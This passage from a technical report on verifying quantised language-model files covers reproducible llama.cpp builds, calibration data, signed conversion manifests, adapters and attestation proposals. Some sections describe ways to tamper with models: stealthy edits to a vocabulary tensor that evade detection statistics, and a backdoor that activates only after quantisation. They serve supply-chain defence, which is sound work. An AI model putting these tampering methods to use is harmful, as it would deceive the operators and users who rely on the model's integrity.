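| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 |

With the card alone, one of the eight files matched completely. With the per-tensor recipe and one compiler setting added, seven matched on x86 (the architecture of most servers) and five on arm64 (which Apple's computers use).

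The recipe lists the number format of each tensor. The label "Q4_K_M" does not determine it, because the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than llama.cpp's standard recipe does. For the 0.8B model on x86, Liu and Tsai reproduced all 23 quantised versions with the recipe, but none with only the format's name. A verifier can copy the recipe from the GGUF header, which always lists the tensors' formats, but has to know to do so.

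The two arm64 files with one mismatched tensor contain blocks whose weights are all zero. The two architectures encode these blocks differently, although both encodings represent the same numbers. The remaining failure, the 7B Q4_K_M file, came from an older llama.cpp release that adapts the quantisation code to the processor of the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six builds of that release, and none reproduced the file.

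### Why honest builds give different files

The compiler setting controls whether the processor calculates a × b + c in two steps, rounding after each, or in one fused step, rounding only once. For example, if a = 1.23, b = 4.56 and c = −5.60, the exact product is 5.6088. A calculator that keeps three significant digits and works in two steps rounds the product to 5.61 and gets a final result of 0.01. With the fused step, it gets 0.0088.

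The quantisation program tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. If two scales are almost equally good, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it keeps, and that can also change the codes in the block. The compiler in the trial fused these steps by default on arm64, while llama.cpp's recent standard build for x86 did not.

In a separate test, Liu and Tsai quantised the same file into four formats on both architectures. With the default settings, three of the four results differed. With the compiler option `-ffp-contract=off`, which turns off fusing, all four matched. For the only model and format they measured, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with the option and 10.744 without it, a difference within the statistical error.

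Other developers had already reported the cause and proposed the option as a change to llama.cpp. The proposal was still open in September 2026.

### Calibration data

Many quantised files also depend on an importance matrix, usually called an imatrix. The quantiser runs the original model on sample text, records how strongly each part of the weights affects the calculation, and then tries to preserve the more important weights more accurately.

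A verifier may be unable to recreate the imatrix exactly, even from the same text. Liu and Tsai tried to do so for the 0.8B model with an identical copy of the text. The new imatrix had the same structure as the published one, but none of its 186 entries was identical. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, and turning off fusing did not remove it. When they quantised the model with their own imatrix, 141 of the 335 tensors came out different.

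The quantiser therefore has to publish the exact imatrix and sign its digest. This fixes which imatrix they used but does not show that it is harmless, since a dishonest quantiser could choose one that damages certain model abilities.

### Why a close match is not enough

A verifier could accept small differences and look only for suspicious ones. Liu and Tsai compared honest differences between builds with deliberate changes to the codes. For the Q4_K_M version of a 1.5B model, an honest change of compiler setting altered 0.22% of the weights. These weights typically changed by 1.4% of the tensor's standard deviation, compared with 27% when a code was moved by one step. A simple statistic could detect random one-step edits once they affected 0.02% to 0.2% of the weights, depending on which environments the verifier had to allow for. At the 0.2% threshold, about two million such edits could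 go unnoticed.

Carefully chosen edits are much harder to detect. Liu and Tsai made small changes to a single row of the tensor that represents the vocabulary. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of the statistics they tested detected the change. The method worked for two of three sentences. Any of these edits would change the digest used in an exact comparison.

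A quantised file can match exactly even when the original model is malicious. Liu and Tsai cite an attack, Mind the Gap, in which the full-precision model behaves normally but its quantised version does not. The publisher prepares the weights so that rounding them correctly activates the hidden behaviour. Anyone who repeats the quantisation gets the same harmful file, and every digest matches. To find such behaviour, an operator has to test the quantised model itself.

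The study is also limited to llama.cpp's quantisation on CPUs and to models of at most 14 billion parameters. Methods that quantise on GPUs, such as GPTQ and AWQ, may not give repeatable results. Nearly all the reproduced files came from Qwen models, although the two files of an IBM Granite model by the same publisher also matched once the recipe was known.

### The manifest a converter should sign

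Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model should sign a manifest listing everything that went into the conversion. For a 40 GB version of the example model, the manifest could look like this.

| Part | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Source digest | The digest of the publisher's signed OMS statement and of the 16-bit GGUF file | It identifies the weights that the converter started from. |
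| Recipe | The number format of every tensor and any special options | The label "Q4_K_M" leaves these open. |
| Calibration data | The digest of the exact imatrix and a download address | Nobody can count on recreating it. |
| Build environment | The llama.cpp release, compiler, processor architecture and build options | Different builds can give different files. |
| Non-weight files | The digests of the tokeniser, prompt template and settings | They affect the model's answers too. |
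| Output digest | The digest of the finished file and of each of its tensors | Users check the file, and rebuilders compare the tensors. |

The source entry needs two digests because the conversion has two stages. The publisher signed the safetensors files, but the quantisation program reads a 16-bit GGUF file, which the converter normally makes from them. Without a link between the two, a verifier could reproduce the quantisation exactly from weights that someone had already altered.

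The quantised file needs tensor digests because llama.cpp writes the imatrix's path on the converter's computer into it. Two people who store the imatrix in different folders get different file digests even if all the tensors are identical. Liu and Tsai compared only tensor data for this reason.

Repeating the quantisation does not check the chat template, because the rebuilder normally copies it from the file under test. A verifier can instead extract the template from the GGUF file and compare it with the publisher's signed `chat_template.jinja`, which takes almost no time. Any difference may be a legitimate correction, since converters sometimes repair faulty templates, but someone should read the difference before using the file.

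An in-toto statement can hold all this, with the quantised file as its subject and the inputs in its predicate. SLSA's format for build records has general fields that can hold calibration data and build settings, but it does not require them to be filled in. Because the statement is an attestation about the model, it can be stored alongside the original signature without invalidating it.

Few users will download 140 GB to check a 40 GB file. Liu and Tsai therefore suggest that independent rebuilders recreate the file and publish signed results in an append-only log. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false file if the conversion always produces the same output. If nobody rebuilds the file, users must trust the converter, though the manifest lets someone check the claim later. Rebuilding a random sample of blocks would take less work but could easily miss a few altered blocks.

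### Adapters

An adapter does not change the original weights, so their signature stays valid. A typical adapter for the example model, a rank-16 LoRA on all the large tensors in each layer, is about 414 MB, and one core can hash it in a third of a second. But an adapter needs a base model to work, and its behaviour depends on which one is used.

If the base model's publisher replaces version 1.0 with version 1.1 in the repository that the adapter's configuration names, the adapter will still load because the tensors have the same shapes, but the combination may be untested. Spoczynski and Melara therefore call for a cryptographic link between adapter and base. The adapter's publisher can create one by including the base model's root digest, or preferably the digest of the base model's complete OMS statement, in the adapter's signed statement.

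The loader has to check both parts before it combines them:

1. It verifies the adapter's signature and reads the base digest from the signed statement.
2. It verifies the base model and compares its digest with the one in the adapter's statement.
3. It combines the two only if they match.

A publisher who signs an adapter with an ordinary OMS signature can record the base model's digest in a small file inside the adapter's folder, and the signature will cover that file. Adapter loaders do not normally read such a file, so the operator needs a program that checks the base model against the digest.

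Many operators run an adapter on a quantised base to save memory. The base digest no longer matches, so the loader must either follow the converter's manifest back to the original or accept only a quantised base that the adapter's publisher has listed. If an operator instead merges the adapter into the weights, 560 of the 723 tensors change and the result needs its own signature. Merging also involves rounding, so the merged model's manifest should also name the software and settings used.

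Some systems choose a combination of adapters and prompt templates for each request. Spoczynski and Melara point out that current attestation systems cannot describe such a combination while letting users check its parts efficiently. An operator could sign a list of permitted combinations, but the list grows quickly if several adapters can run together.

### Fine-tuning only some layers

Suppose a company retrains the last 10 of the model's 80 layers and freezes the rest. This changes 90 of the 723 tensors, or about 17 GB of data. If the company has kept the old tensor digests, it needs to hash only the 90 new tensors and sign a new list. One core can do this in about 14 seconds, instead of almost two minutes for the whole model. With ordinary file digests, the company would have to hash every file that contains a changed tensor. Combining 723 digests takes almost no time, so using lattice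 hashing to update a combined digest would save little.

Reusing old digests carries little risk for users. If someone has secretly altered a frozen tensor, the company will sign the old digest but publish the altered tensor. The user's check will then fail, so nobody will run the altered model, though the company may have to explain the failure.

Gan and Ghodsi mention that their per-tensor digests could be used to audit this kind of fine-tuning. An auditor can compare the two signed lists without downloading any weights and confirm that only the last 10 layers have changed. The lists do not show how the company changed those layers, so the comparison would look the same if it had trained a backdoor into them.

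Tensor digests can also save storage and checking time when an operator runs many related models. Ten versions that differ only in their last 10 layers take up about 294 GB instead of 1.4 TB if the operator stores each identical tensor once. Spoczynski and Melara propose such a store, in which the shared tensors need checking only once. This is safe only if untrusted programs can't write to the store.

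Full fine-tuning changes almost every tensor, so it offers no such savings. It is also much harder to repeat than quantisation, because the training data may be private and small rounding differences build up over thousands of steps. A user who wants evidence about the fine-tuning needs a record from the training process.

### The IETF draft

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data to the model's answers. The training data, the weights, the quantised version (if there is one) and the deployment on a server each have a record, and the server also signs every answer. Each record contains the digest of the one before it, so an auditor can follow the chain backwards.

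The quantisation record contains the digests of the source weights, the finished file and the quantisation program, as well as the digests and rounding error of each layer. It names the method, for example "gguf-q4_k_m", but has no field for calibration data. A verifier also cannot learn from the program's digest how to build an equivalent program for another processor. In the Qwen trial, most files did not match without details that this record lacks.

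Sharif recommends rejecting quantised models whose errors exceed a set limit. This would catch crude damage, but the edits behind the "hot" example were small, and a limit loose enough to allow ordinary rounding errors would probably allow them too. A dishonest converter could also report false error figures, which only someone with both sets of weights could disprove.

The March 2026 version has further gaps. Its weight digests do not cover tensor names, types or shapes. Its procedure for checking the whole chain goes from the deployment record to the original weights and skips the quantisation record. It also has no field for identifying the base of a fine-tuned model.

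The draft is an individual submission, which anyone can make, and has no backing from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Liu and Tsai list a second version, dated 26 August 2026, and still find no requirement to record the calibration data or build details.

### Atlas

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) instead uses special hardware to attest to each step. The software that trains or converts the model runs in a trusted execution environment, such as a virtual machine isolated by Intel TDX. Atlas hashes all of a step's inputs and outputs, then signs these digests, together with measurements of the software, using a key from the protected environment. Each signed record includes the digests of the records for its inputs, and a public log based on Sigstore's Rekor stores all the records.

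With this evidence, a verifier does not need to repeat the step, so the method also suits fine-tuning. The record would include the imatrix if the conversion step read it as an input. But the verifier has to trust the hardware and decide that the recorded software is acceptable. If the software trains on poisoned data, the record will be correct but the model will still be harmful.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas, a prototype, on the fine-tuning of two fairly small models, a BERT language model and a model that ranks search results. They report that it added less than 8% to training time and that storing earlier results cut checking time by up to half, but they call these tests preliminary and give no detailed measurements. They did not test quantisation. They leave training across several machines, which a 70-billion-parameter model would probably need, to future work, and the hardware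 protection did not yet fully cover GPUs.

| | Sharif's draft | Atlas | Liu and Tsai's manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and output | Digests of both | Digests of all inputs and outputs | Digests of both |
| Per-tensor recipe | Only the name of the method | If the recorded configuration includes it | Yes |
| Calibration data | No | If the step reads it as an input | Yes |
| Build environment | A digest of the program | Measurements signed by the hardware | Details that others can use to rebuild |
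| Whom or what the user must trust | The converter | The hardware and the approved software | At least one honest rebuilder |
| Standing | Individual draft | Prototype with two case studies | Proposal, partly tested on a few models |

Liu and Tsai would use trusted hardware only where nobody can reproduce the output exactly, as may be the case with quantisation on GPUs. Preferring reproduction makes sense for llama.cpp files, because anyone with the inputs and a suitable computer can repeat the work, while a hardware record makes every user depend on the same manufacturer.
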